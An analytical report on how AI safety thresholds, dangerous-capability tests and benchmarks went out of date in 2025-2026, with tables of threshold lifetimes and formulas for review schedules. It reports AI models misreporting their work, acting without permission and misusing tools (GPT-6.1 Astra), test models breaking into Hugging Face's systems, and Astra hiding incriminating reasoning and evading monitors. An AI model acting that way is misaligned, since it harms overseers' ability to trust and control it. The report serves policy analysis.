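Both studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the contrast in their results at least partly reflects the difference between answering questions and doing laboratory work. Participants in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Models often gave wrong answers when asked to design DNA, and a novice is unlikely to notice such errors. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work, and heavier users did no better at growing cells.

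The laboratory trial does not show that models are safe. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case, because people are getting better at using models, and specialised tools now make fewer of the errors that held participants back. But the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some steps, so even the few who succeeded did not show they could do the whole job. The safest conclusion is that test scores in mid-2025 greatly exaggerated how much a model helped an untrained person with practical work.

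That conclusion was about old models by the time the results came out. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was still running, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 by the time Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. Six days later, Anthropic made its complaint that newer models replace the tested ones before such trials end. It did not name the trial it had supported, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found, co-funded this one.

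### Expert panels in 2026

Expert opinion is quicker to collect than laboratory results. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists in biology and chemistry to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it matches one of the world's leading specialists. The biologists' median was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. With that much disagreement, a panel of this size cannot rate the model precisely.

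Anthropic also commissioned a defensive exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant diseases, and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

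This result suggests that a model can replace much specialist knowledge, at least on paper. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to create a novel weapon. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Sixteen months and several models after Opus 4, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether its model crossed the threshold for known weapons, and it kept treating Mythos 5.1 as though it had.

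### Tests of AI research

Models also outgrew the tests for AI research, and in less time. Anthropic's early tests of autonomy used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, while the threshold it adopted in March 2025 was the ability to automate the whole job of an entry-level researcher. A model that fails such tasks cannot do that job, but one that completes them may still be poor at choosing what to work on or at noticing that a month-long project has gone wrong.

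At first the tests were sufficient. In a pilot report based on evidence up to August 2025, Anthropic (2025) ruled out the threshold for Opus 4. By the release of Opus 4.5 that November, less than eight months after adopting the threshold, Anthropic was warning that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. It repeated the warning for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

According to METR, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated by the time it assessed Opus 4.6, so the company relied on a survey of employees who had used the model. One question was whether Opus 4.6 had at least an even chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR pointed out that one respondent never directly answered this question.

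Employees probably know better than anyone what a model can do in their own jobs. But they know that answering "yes" would create work for the company, and they may compare the model with themselves more than with a beginner. METR (2026) found that the report, as first submitted, did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion about automated research.

The next model, Claude Mythos Preview, was the first that Anthropic assessed under its rewritten policy. The system card put less weight on determining whether the model had crossed specific thresholds and more on the overall level of risk, according to *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of that part of the card. In an outside test of AI research, Mythos Preview found four of five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6, so a later model could improve on its score by only one.

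Anthropic then built a harder measure, CoBench, from technical problems that its own staff had already solved. The score is the share of these problems for which a model finds the underlying cause. Anthropic excluded problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, and it estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. Mowshowitz gives the results from the August 2026 Risk Report:

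| Model | CoBench score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3 |
| "Model 2", for internal use only | 62.8 |

Models can still improve on CoBench, and outsiders cannot train on it because the problems are private. But some of the room for improvement exists because Anthropic removed the easy problems. It would have to remove more as models improved, and new scores would then not be comparable with old ones. The results are also noisy. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are broadly similar models but differ by 4.5 points, so Model 2's 8-point lead is not overwhelming evidence of a large improvement. The 85 per cent mark is Anthropic's own judgement, and finding the cause of a known problem is only part of a researcher's job.

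In the same report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. Its reason, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), was that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the research threshold either. It reasoned that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress and that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, particularly the senior ones. METR's outside testing was consistent with this. Ten weeks later Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of forecasts about future models. In under two years the company had gone from timed tasks to staff surveys, then to measurements of its own progress, and finally to forecasts.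 Each new kind of evidence was closer to the danger described in the threshold and harder for outsiders to check.

### How long hard benchmarks last

Developers of benchmarks that don't test dangerous capabilities face the same pace of improvement. Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

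SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI released in August 2024, lasted 18 months. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the scores had lost their value, because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. A high score therefore no longer proved even the narrow skill the benchmark was supposed to measure. Both lifetimes fit the pattern of early saturation that Akhtar and colleagues found across language benchmarks.

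A trigger test, which is meant to rule out a dangerous capability, can become outdated sooner than a general benchmark of the same difficulty. Researchers can use a benchmark to compare models until scores approach 100 per cent, but a trigger test loses most of its value once models pass the danger threshold, which may be as low as 22 per cent. Tests in newer risk categories can also stop being useful quickly. In September 2026, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the model had been persuading simulated people.

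A benchmark that models have outgrown is also easier to replace than a dangerous-capability test. When SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful, developers could report scores on newer coding tests, and little depended on the change. Anthropic has no newer test that could rule out a model helping with known biological weapons, so it keeps the safeguards on for each new model without such a test.

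## Cyber thresholds and restricted releases, 2025 to 2026

Developers can test for hacking ability more directly than for most other dangers they track, because they can have a model attack real software on an isolated machine and see whether it breaks in. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and six months later it could not rule out that another model was Critical. By then Anthropic, whose policy had no cyber threshold, had withheld a model from the public because of its hacking skills.

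### OpenAI's two levels

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches High in cybersecurity when it removes a bottleneck that had limited the scale of attacks. It could do this by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful security flaws.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks, with no human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from nothing more than a broad goal. (Security researchers call a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about a "zero-day", because the maker has had no time to fix it.)

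The levels also differ in when safeguards must be ready. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it must also sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

In December 2025, before OpenAI reached either level, Coulton (2025) reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* that the company was already assuming new models could pose High risk.

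| Date | OpenAI's position on cyber ability | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | Adopts the current framework | – |
| 10 December 2025 | Plans as though new models could be High | 8 months |
| February 2026 | Deploys the first model it treats as High | 2 months |
| 7 August 2026 | Cannot rule out Critical for Astra | 6 months |
| 1 September 2026 | Confirms that Astra is Critical | 25 days |

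GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, was still rated High, although OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards at every launch since February. Staff can tell from such a broad level that a model needs protections, but not how strong they have to be.

### How the cyber tests ran out

Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions, could no longer separate the best models by April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every exercise. hugobowne's *Overview* of the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, reports this result and a score of 0.83 out of 1 on CyberGym, where models reproduce known flaws in real software. Nearly all existing cyber benchmarks were saturated by then, according to hugobowne's *Section 3*.

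Five months later, Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the same flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. These flaws had become public between June and August 2026. Astra did far better than Sol on the new test. It also found and used two zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, although OpenAI had built the test around known ones.

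Researchers constantly disclose new flaws, so a developer can renew a test like this much more easily than a biology test. But each version will go out of date quickly, because the next model's training data may include the published flaws. The test has only 20 cases, so each one accounts for five percentage points of the score.

The more direct tests were more convincing. Experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found flaws in both and built working attacks. OpenAI could then say that Astra had reached the threshold, less than four weeks after finding that it could not rule this out. In biology, Anthropic was still at the "cannot rule out" stage sixteen months after it first activated its stronger safeguards.

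The cyber decision still required judgement. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" critical systems, while the expert tests it described publicly involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also said Astra could work "without a person guiding each step", a looser condition than working without any human help.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put the model on general sale. Its Project Glasswing programme gave organisations that maintain important software access to the model for defensive security work only. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the partners included Amazon Web Services, and Anthropic announced no plans for a commercial release.

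Anthropic had found that the model could autonomously discover and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers. This capability is close to the first of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical, and Anthropic reported it four months before OpenAI announced its finding about Astra. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz called the model the first since GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld entirely from the public. He thought the case for withholding was much stronger this time, because Anthropic knew what attackers could do with its model, while OpenAI had acted on a general worry in 2019.

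Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Its assessment under the policy covered known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. Hacking was in a separate chapter, so the model's most alarming ability lay outside the company's formal thresholds. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from the dangers the policy did cover remained low.

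Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, the same day the company dropped cyber operations from its policy. The timing does not show that one event caused the other, and the old policy had no cyber threshold. But within six weeks, cyber risk had become Anthropic's main reason for withholding the model.

Readers disagreed about what the footnote meant. In a discussion of the post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* on the forum LessWrong, one interpretation was that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter found this too pessimistic and suggested that the policy dealt with a different kind of danger, such as an AI system that had become too powerful in general.

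Both can be true, partly because of how Anthropic defines a catastrophe. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the word refers to harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. In Anthropic's separate framework for complying with the law, the examples start at more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. A wave of hacking could easily cost $1 billion without destabilising the world. Even a well-written policy will not cover such an attack if it concentrates on the worst outcomes.

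Because the restriction on Mythos Preview was voluntary, it also had no formal condition for ending. Anthropic said it was developing safeguards for the next generation of models it would release generally, and would use what it learned from Mythos Preview. OpenAI, by contrast, set a date to review its decision when it withheld GPT-2.

### The Astra finding and the pauses

OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August 2026 and announced it the next day. The company was still dealing with a July emergency that did not involve Astra, in which other models it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems.

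OpenAI then paused several kinds of work, for different reasons. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety, and that its framework had committed it to pausing once a model became Critical. In its account of 1 September, OpenAI linked the two-week pause, which affected some of its reinforcement learning, to the July incident rather than to the Critical threshold. The company used the time to secure the systems on which it trains and tests models.

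The Critical finding also led OpenAI to stop all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, extend its monitoring to every use of the model with tools, and arrange for government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. Some training continued because it already met the new requirements, but on 18 August a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold. So was the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, which restarted on 28 August.

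Also on 18 August, OpenAI said that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) presented this as an admission that the rulebook was outdated. That goes a little too far, since OpenAI kept the Critical threshold and was acting on it at the time. OpenAI was concerned that models had become dangerous to train and test, while most of its requirements applied only at release.

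### Release at the Critical level

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first finding, with its Critical rating unchanged. According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were due to get it within days. OpenAI reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

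OpenAI had trained Astra to resist attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI relied on separate filters and account checks to catch the requests Astra did not refuse.

OpenAI also disclosed a problem with another of its protections, the monitors that partly depend on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Astra could control this reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol in ordinary use, so the weakness may not matter much yet. But a company cannot assume that the same monitoring will work as well on its next model.

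Astra's release also helps to date the end of the restriction on Mythos Preview, because the restriction lost much of its purpose once the public could use a comparable model. WBAP's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026) shows that Astra was reaching ChatGPT users by 8 September, five months after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

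The decision on Mythos Preview may have stopped applying earlier. By June, TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* had reported that many people thought Anthropic's Fable was ahead of OpenAI's models, although the article also called Fable "now-banned". If Fable counts as a general release, the decision lasted about two months; otherwise it lasted about five. Both periods are shorter than the six months that passed before two students published their copy of GPT-2.

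The comparison with GPT-2 is imperfect, because the students' copy gave everyone the ability that OpenAI had withheld, while OpenAI tried to block Astra's hacking abilities for most users. This approach lets far more people benefit from a very capable model than restricting access to the whole model, as Anthropic had done, but it depends on the safeguards working.

### Rules for each stage of a model's life

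OpenAI published two documents that autumn about how it would go beyond its framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers should have to present a structured safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Starting this type of work would trigger the requirement whatever the model's capability level, so there is no capability threshold to go out of date, though someone still has to decide which runs count as frontier.

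OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's development and use. OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research. It tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and guards against misuse and misbehaviour after release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that training now runs offline and that work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has connected to the internet.

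OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Its 30-minute target from August is for notifying staff of a problem, and a late alert would limit the usefulness of a fast halt.

The main change is when protection begins. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised safeguards against severe harm during development only for Critical models, whereas the November measures cover frontier models in general, starting with training. The risk categories did not change. According to the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the day before, OpenAI was still tracking biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

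### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

None of those three categories describes the problem that led OpenAI to cancel a model on 28 September. Zeff (2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*'s *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more prone to continue tasks without asking permission. It also sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It ‘Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar’ for Safety*, reported OpenAI's confirmation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

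OpenAI's framework could have covered this indirectly. On 1 September the company had written that safeguards for a model with Astra's hacking ability must prevent both attacks by its users and harmful actions the model takes on its own. A successor that exceeded its instructions more often might fail that requirement, and OpenAI could then have blocked it on cybersecurity grounds. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by citing alignment tests and reliability. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had also covered alignment and the framework's categories in separate chapters.

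The cancellation shows that a company can hold back a model even when it has no matching threshold, as Anthropic had done in April. Jain used a different kind of standard, comparing the new model with the one before it. Such a comparison was a poor argument for publishing the full GPT-2, but it is more useful for stopping a release, because it requires a new model to behave at least as well as the old one.

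Even so, developers will face more risk each year if their models become more capable but behave no better, so the same standard of behaviour may not be good enough. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by almost every available measure, but warned that its rare harmful actions could be very concerning because it was so skilled at hacking.

### Whether the Critical threshold worked

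The case for the threshold is that OpenAI acted on it within a day, before releasing the model, even though this set back its research somewhat. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, this was possibly the first time a leading laboratory had slowed one of its own models over cyber risk. OpenAI also left the threshold's definition unchanged, whereas Anthropic had repeatedly reworded its thresholds for automated research as its models approached them. The article raised the question of whether OpenAI would keep to the framework under commercial pressure. Seven weeks later, OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, which is some evidence that it was willing to give up a release.

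The case against it is that the safeguards came after the finding. Sixteen months after OpenAI put off specifying the Critical safeguards, much of its research on Astra could not meet the security standard it now thought necessary. It had treated models as High since February, so it had at least six months' notice that the next level might be close. The pause that supporters cite as a success resulted partly from this lack of preparation. If the secure systems had been ready, OpenAI could have moved the work onto them and continued.

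Defenders can fairly reply that some safeguards cannot be designed before the model exists. OpenAI needed Astra itself to teach it to refuse harmful requests, and could not know which tricks would work on the model until people had tried them. But developers can largely plan in advance how to isolate test machines from the internet or limit what they can reach, since those measures hardly depend on which model is running.

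In August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Just over three months later, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety work could catch up.

The July incident is the strongest evidence that the threshold was too high. Astra, the first model OpenAI designated as Critical, was not involved, so the models that caused the harm were below the level at which the framework required safeguards during development. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the incident would have been prevented by the protections it already used for released models, but it was not applying them to models it was still testing.

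By the definitions used here, OpenAI's rule on when development safeguards must begin went out of date in July 2026, fifteen months after the company adopted it. The Critical definition itself still worked in September, when a dangerous model met it. OpenAI announced compulsory monitoring for a wider range of models within about a month of the incident, and published its arrangements for every stage of development about three months after that.

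## How often thresholds would have needed review

The table compares OpenAI's rule on development safeguards with 22 other thresholds set since 2019. Lifetimes and revision lags are in months. A plus sign means the figure is a minimum, because the threshold had not failed or nobody had revised it.

| Line | Set | What put it out of date | Lifetime | Revised | Revision lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
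| *Restricted models* | | | | | |
| GPT-2, full version | Feb 2019 | Brown replica, Aug 2019 | 6 | Nov 2019 | 2½ |
| GPT-3 weights | June 2020 | BLOOM, July 2022 | 25 | never released | – |
| DALL-E 2 | Apr 2022 | Stable Diffusion, Aug 2022 | 4½ | Sept 2022 | 1 |
| LLaMA weights | Feb 2023 | leak, Mar 2023 | ¼ | July 2023 | 4½ |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026 | 5 | – | – |
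| *EU AI Act categories* | | | | | |
| Tiers by intended purpose | Apr 2021 | ChatGPT, Nov 2022 | 19 | Aug 2024 | 20 |
| Labels as the only rule for deepfakes | Aug 2024 | Grok images, Jan 2026 | 17 | July 2026 | 7 |
| Original bans | Aug 2024 | nothing so far | 28+ | – | – |
| *US chip limits* | | | | | |
| Two-part limit | Oct 2022 | A800, Nov 2022 | 1 | Oct 2023 | 11 |
| Control of shipments but not rental | Oct 2022 | reports of rental, by Oct 2023 | 12 at most | Nov 2026 | 37 |
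| Performance and density limits | Oct 2023 | o1-preview, Sept 2024 | 11 | Apr 2025 | 7 |
| *Compute thresholds* | | | | | |
| US order, biology, 10^23 | Oct 2023 | xTrimoPGLM, July 2023 | 0 | revoked Jan 2025 | – |
| US order, general, 10^26 | Oct 2023 | nothing while in force | 14+ | revoked Jan 2025 | – |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 | Dec 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, Dec 2024 | 12 | not yet | 24+ |
| California SB 53, 10^26 | Sept 2025 | nothing clear so far | 14+ | – | – |
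| *Company thresholds* | | | | | |
| Anthropic, known biological weapons | Sept 2023 | nothing so far | 38+ | – | – |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | Mar 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | 8 | Feb 2026 | 3 |
| OpenAI, High in biology | Apr 2025 | nothing so far | 19+ | – | – |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Apr 2025 | nothing so far | 19+ | – | – |
| OpenAI, safeguards during development | Apr 2025 | Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | 15 | Aug 2026 | 1 |
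| *Trigger tests* | | | | | |
| Anthropic's quick biology tests | Sept 2023 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 20 | no replacement | 18+ |
| OpenAI's biology tests | Dec 2023 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 19 | – | – |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Apr 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Oct 2024 | 0 | – | – |

The table leaves out changes that companies made because the original wording was poor or because they wanted more freedom. It also leaves out the release of Stable Diffusion's weights, which Stability AI had always planned, and the EU's high-risk rules, which nobody has had to follow yet.

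Eleven of the 23 lines were out of date within a year, seven of them within six months. For lines not yet out of date, the medians below use the minimum lifespan.

| Kind of line | Failed | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted models | 5 of 5 | 5 months |
| EU AI Act categories | 2 of 3 | 19 months |
| US chip limits | 3 of 3 | 11 months |
| Compute thresholds | 2 of 4 | at least 13 months |
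| Company thresholds | 2 of 5 | at least 19 months |
| Trigger tests | 3 of 3 | 19 months |

With so few cases, these medians describe what happened only roughly and are a poor basis for predicting the next failure. They also depend on which event counts as the failure. They are probably too low, because thresholds that keep working without attracting attention are harder to find.

Companies and governments differ more clearly in how long they took to change a line that had failed. Companies took a median of two and a half months, and governments took about fifteen. Government lines that failed had lasted a median of twelve months, so they typically spent longer out of date than working. The companies' speed is less impressive because four of their five changes relaxed a restriction or dropped a threshold, and only the change to OpenAI's monitoring rule added protection.

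### How long headroom lasts

For compute thresholds, a regulator can estimate the first review date in advance. Suppose a threshold is k times the largest training run of the day, and the largest run grows by a factor of g each year. After t years the largest run has grown by a factor of g^t, and it reaches the threshold when g^t = k. Taking logarithms gives:

**t = ln k / ln g**

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at twice the compute of the largest training run lasts about five months, one at ten times lasts 17 months and one at a hundred times lasts 34. Each tenfold increase in the threshold adds only about 17 months.

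When President Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023, the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP was 4.8 times GPT-4's estimated training compute. The formula gives ln 4.8 / ln 5, or 0.97 years, so a model would have been expected to cross the threshold in October 2024. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for the growth rate is fourfold to sixfold, which puts the date between September and December. Grok-3 crossed the threshold in February 2025, fifteen and a half months after the order.

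The forecast was early because the largest runs grow in jumps. Google announced Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five weeks after Biden signed the order. The largest model that Kumar and Manning list for 2024 is GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25, so by their figures the record did not rise that year. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, headlines in autumn 2024 declared scaling dead because companies were reportedly getting too little from larger pre-training runs. Then Grok-3 used nine times as much compute as Gemini Ultra. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok-3, growth averaged almost exactly fivefold a year.

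The formula therefore gives a reasonable date for a first review, with an error of several months. A regulator who had used it in 2023 would have reviewed the threshold in October 2024, four months before anyone crossed it. When k is below 1, the formula gives a negative time. The EU's threshold was a fifth of Gemini Ultra's compute, so the formula puts its crossing a year before negotiators agreed on it. GPT-4 actually crossed it nine months before the agreement.

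### How often to reset a moving threshold

Some regulators may want a threshold to follow the frontier continuously. If they set it exactly at their target, and the target then grows 4.5-fold a year, the threshold will be too low by a factor of two after ln 2 / ln 4.5 years, or about five and a half months. They would have to reset it at least that often to keep it within a factor of two.

Regulators can double the time between reviews by setting a threshold at twice the current target. The threshold is then right after five and a half months and too low by a factor of two after eleven. But for the first few months it misses some models that regulators wanted to cover, so this works best where they have another way to reach those models.

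Each review has to start early enough to leave time to change the rule. When the Commission itself amends the AI Act's lists or thresholds, Parliament and the Council have three months to object. If the Commission did not allow for growth during that time, it would have to begin each amendment two and a half months after the last one took effect to keep the threshold within a factor of two of the target. If either institution extended the period by another three months, as it may, even continuous review would not be enough, because the target grows 2.1-fold in half a year.

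Thresholds would have needed review less often if the trigger were the number of models above them. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, that number passes 20 in 2024 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, in 2026 for 10^26, and in 2028 for 10^27. Raising a threshold tenfold would therefore delay the next review by about two years. These forecasts are uncertain, however. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. It concluded that regulators would have to deal with many models or keep raising the threshold.

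Growth rates can also change. Epoch AI combines benchmark results into an index of capability. The best score on this index rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning training, and has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A capability threshold set 14 points above the best model would have lasted 28 months at the old rate and lasts 12 at the new one. A regulator who had fixed the review date in summer 2024 could therefore have reviewed the threshold up to 16 months after a model reached it, so each review should also check the growth rate used to set the next date.

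### The calendars in force

Several policies and laws already require regular reviews. The last column shows how much the largest training run would grow between reviews at a rate of 4.5 times per year.

| Rule | What is reviewed | Interval | Frontier growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | dangerous abilities of models | 3 months | 1.5-fold |
| Anthropic's policy, October 2024 | dangerous abilities of models | 6 months | 2.1-fold |
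| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | overall risk, in Risk Reports | 3 to 6 months | 1.5- to 2.1-fold |
| EU Code of Practice | reports on a developer's most capable models | 6 months | 2.1-fold |
| EU Code of Practice | a developer's safety framework | 12 months | 4.5-fold |
| EU AI Act | lists of bans and high-risk uses | 12 months | 4.5-fold |
| EU AI Act | compute threshold | "when necessary" | no limit |
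| California SB 53 | definitions, including the compute threshold | 12 months | 4.5-fold |

Developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show how they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign also promise to review their frameworks earlier if they have reason to think the frameworks are no longer adequate.

The AI Act's review schedule is poorly matched to how quickly its parts go out of date. The Commission has to review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, although most entries describe activities that change slowly, such as recruitment and exam scoring. It has no fixed date for reviewing the compute threshold, which goes out of date faster than anything else in the law.

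California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, fifteen months after Governor Newsom signed the law. If the largest training run grew 4.5-fold a year, it would grow almost sevenfold in that time.

Most companies' scheduled reviews don't cover whether a threshold is in the right place. Anthropic's regular evaluations in 2023 and 2024 checked whether a model had reached a threshold, and a company can do that on time for years without reviewing the threshold itself. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

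Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer to showing how often thresholds need review. The company published the first in February 2026 and the second in August. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), lists two of the four thresholds in the company's policy as updated since the first report.

Outside checking takes longer than the reports' timetable suggests. Anthropic intends to ask its reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report. The August report's section on automated research described Anthropic's models as they stood 16 weeks before METR published its review of that section on 5 November. Anthropic released a new model four days after the review. If a company reports every six months and outsiders take nearly four months to respond, readers have an independently checked account of the current models for only a small part of the year.

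### What a faster calendar would have caught

Reviewing a threshold means checking whether it still marks the danger, and revising it means changing the rule. A calendar can guarantee the review but not the revision. In five of the seven cases where a government's line failed, officials knew about the problem long before they fixed it:

- Belgium and Slovenia raised the problem of general-purpose AI with other EU governments in November 2021, and the new rules entered into force 33 months later.
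- EU legislators addressed fake intimate images in a directive of May 2024, but did not ban the tools until July 2026.
- The press reported NVIDIA's A800 a month after the first chip limit, and the replacement took another eleven months.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security asked cloud companies about rented chips in October 2023 and controlled rental in November 2026.
- Complaints about the EU's compute threshold were public by February 2025, and the Commission has still not changed it.

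If the EU had reviewed its compute threshold every six months from December 2023, the second review, in December 2024, would have found the problem. Even without such a review, public complaints followed two months later, and outside researchers formally recommended a new number in October 2025. Faster reviews could have brought that recommendation forward by about ten months, but they would not have shortened the fourteen months since then, in which the Commission has had the recommendation and not made a decision.

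More frequent reviews would not have prevented the other two government failures either. An existing model already exceeded the American biology threshold on the day Biden signed it, so the threshold needed a check before adoption. The Bureau set its chip limits in 2023 and reconsidered its rules in December 2024, three months after o1-preview appeared, but still did not restrict the H20.

OpenAI's rule on development safeguards provides the best case for scheduled reviews. If OpenAI had reviewed the rule every six months after adopting it in April 2025, reviews would have fallen in October 2025 and April 2026. The second would have come two months after OpenAI deployed its first model classed as High in cybersecurity and three months before the Hugging Face breach. Reviewers could have asked then whether such models needed stronger protection during testing. They might still have reached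 the wrong answer, since OpenAI had underestimated the model involved in the breach.

Regular reporting has also caught at least one mistake. Anthropic's February Risk Report left out contractors' chats. Without a second report to write, a company might have fixed the chat platforms and never revisited the rating that depended on them.

When disagreement is delaying a change to a threshold, requiring regulators to decide would help more than another review. The AI Act could require the Commission to decide by a given date whether to raise, lower or keep its compute threshold, and to publish its reasons. The Commission could still choose badly, but it would have to justify leaving the threshold unchanged.

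### Reviews triggered by events

A company can review its thresholds when something changes, rather than on a fixed date. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment once effective compute had grown fourfold, or once a model had six months of improvements made after its main training. If compute grows fivefold a year and better methods double its effect every nine months, effective compute grows about 12.6-fold a year. A fourfold increase then takes ln 4 / ln 12.6 years, or about six and a half months.

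At the average pace of progress, this trigger would start a review about as often as a six-month schedule, but the two differ when progress is uneven. Raw compute alone rose more than fourfold from Gemini Ultra to Grok-3, so a rule like this applied to the whole industry would have started a review immediately. In a year of slow progress, testers would repeat somewhat less work than under a six-month schedule.

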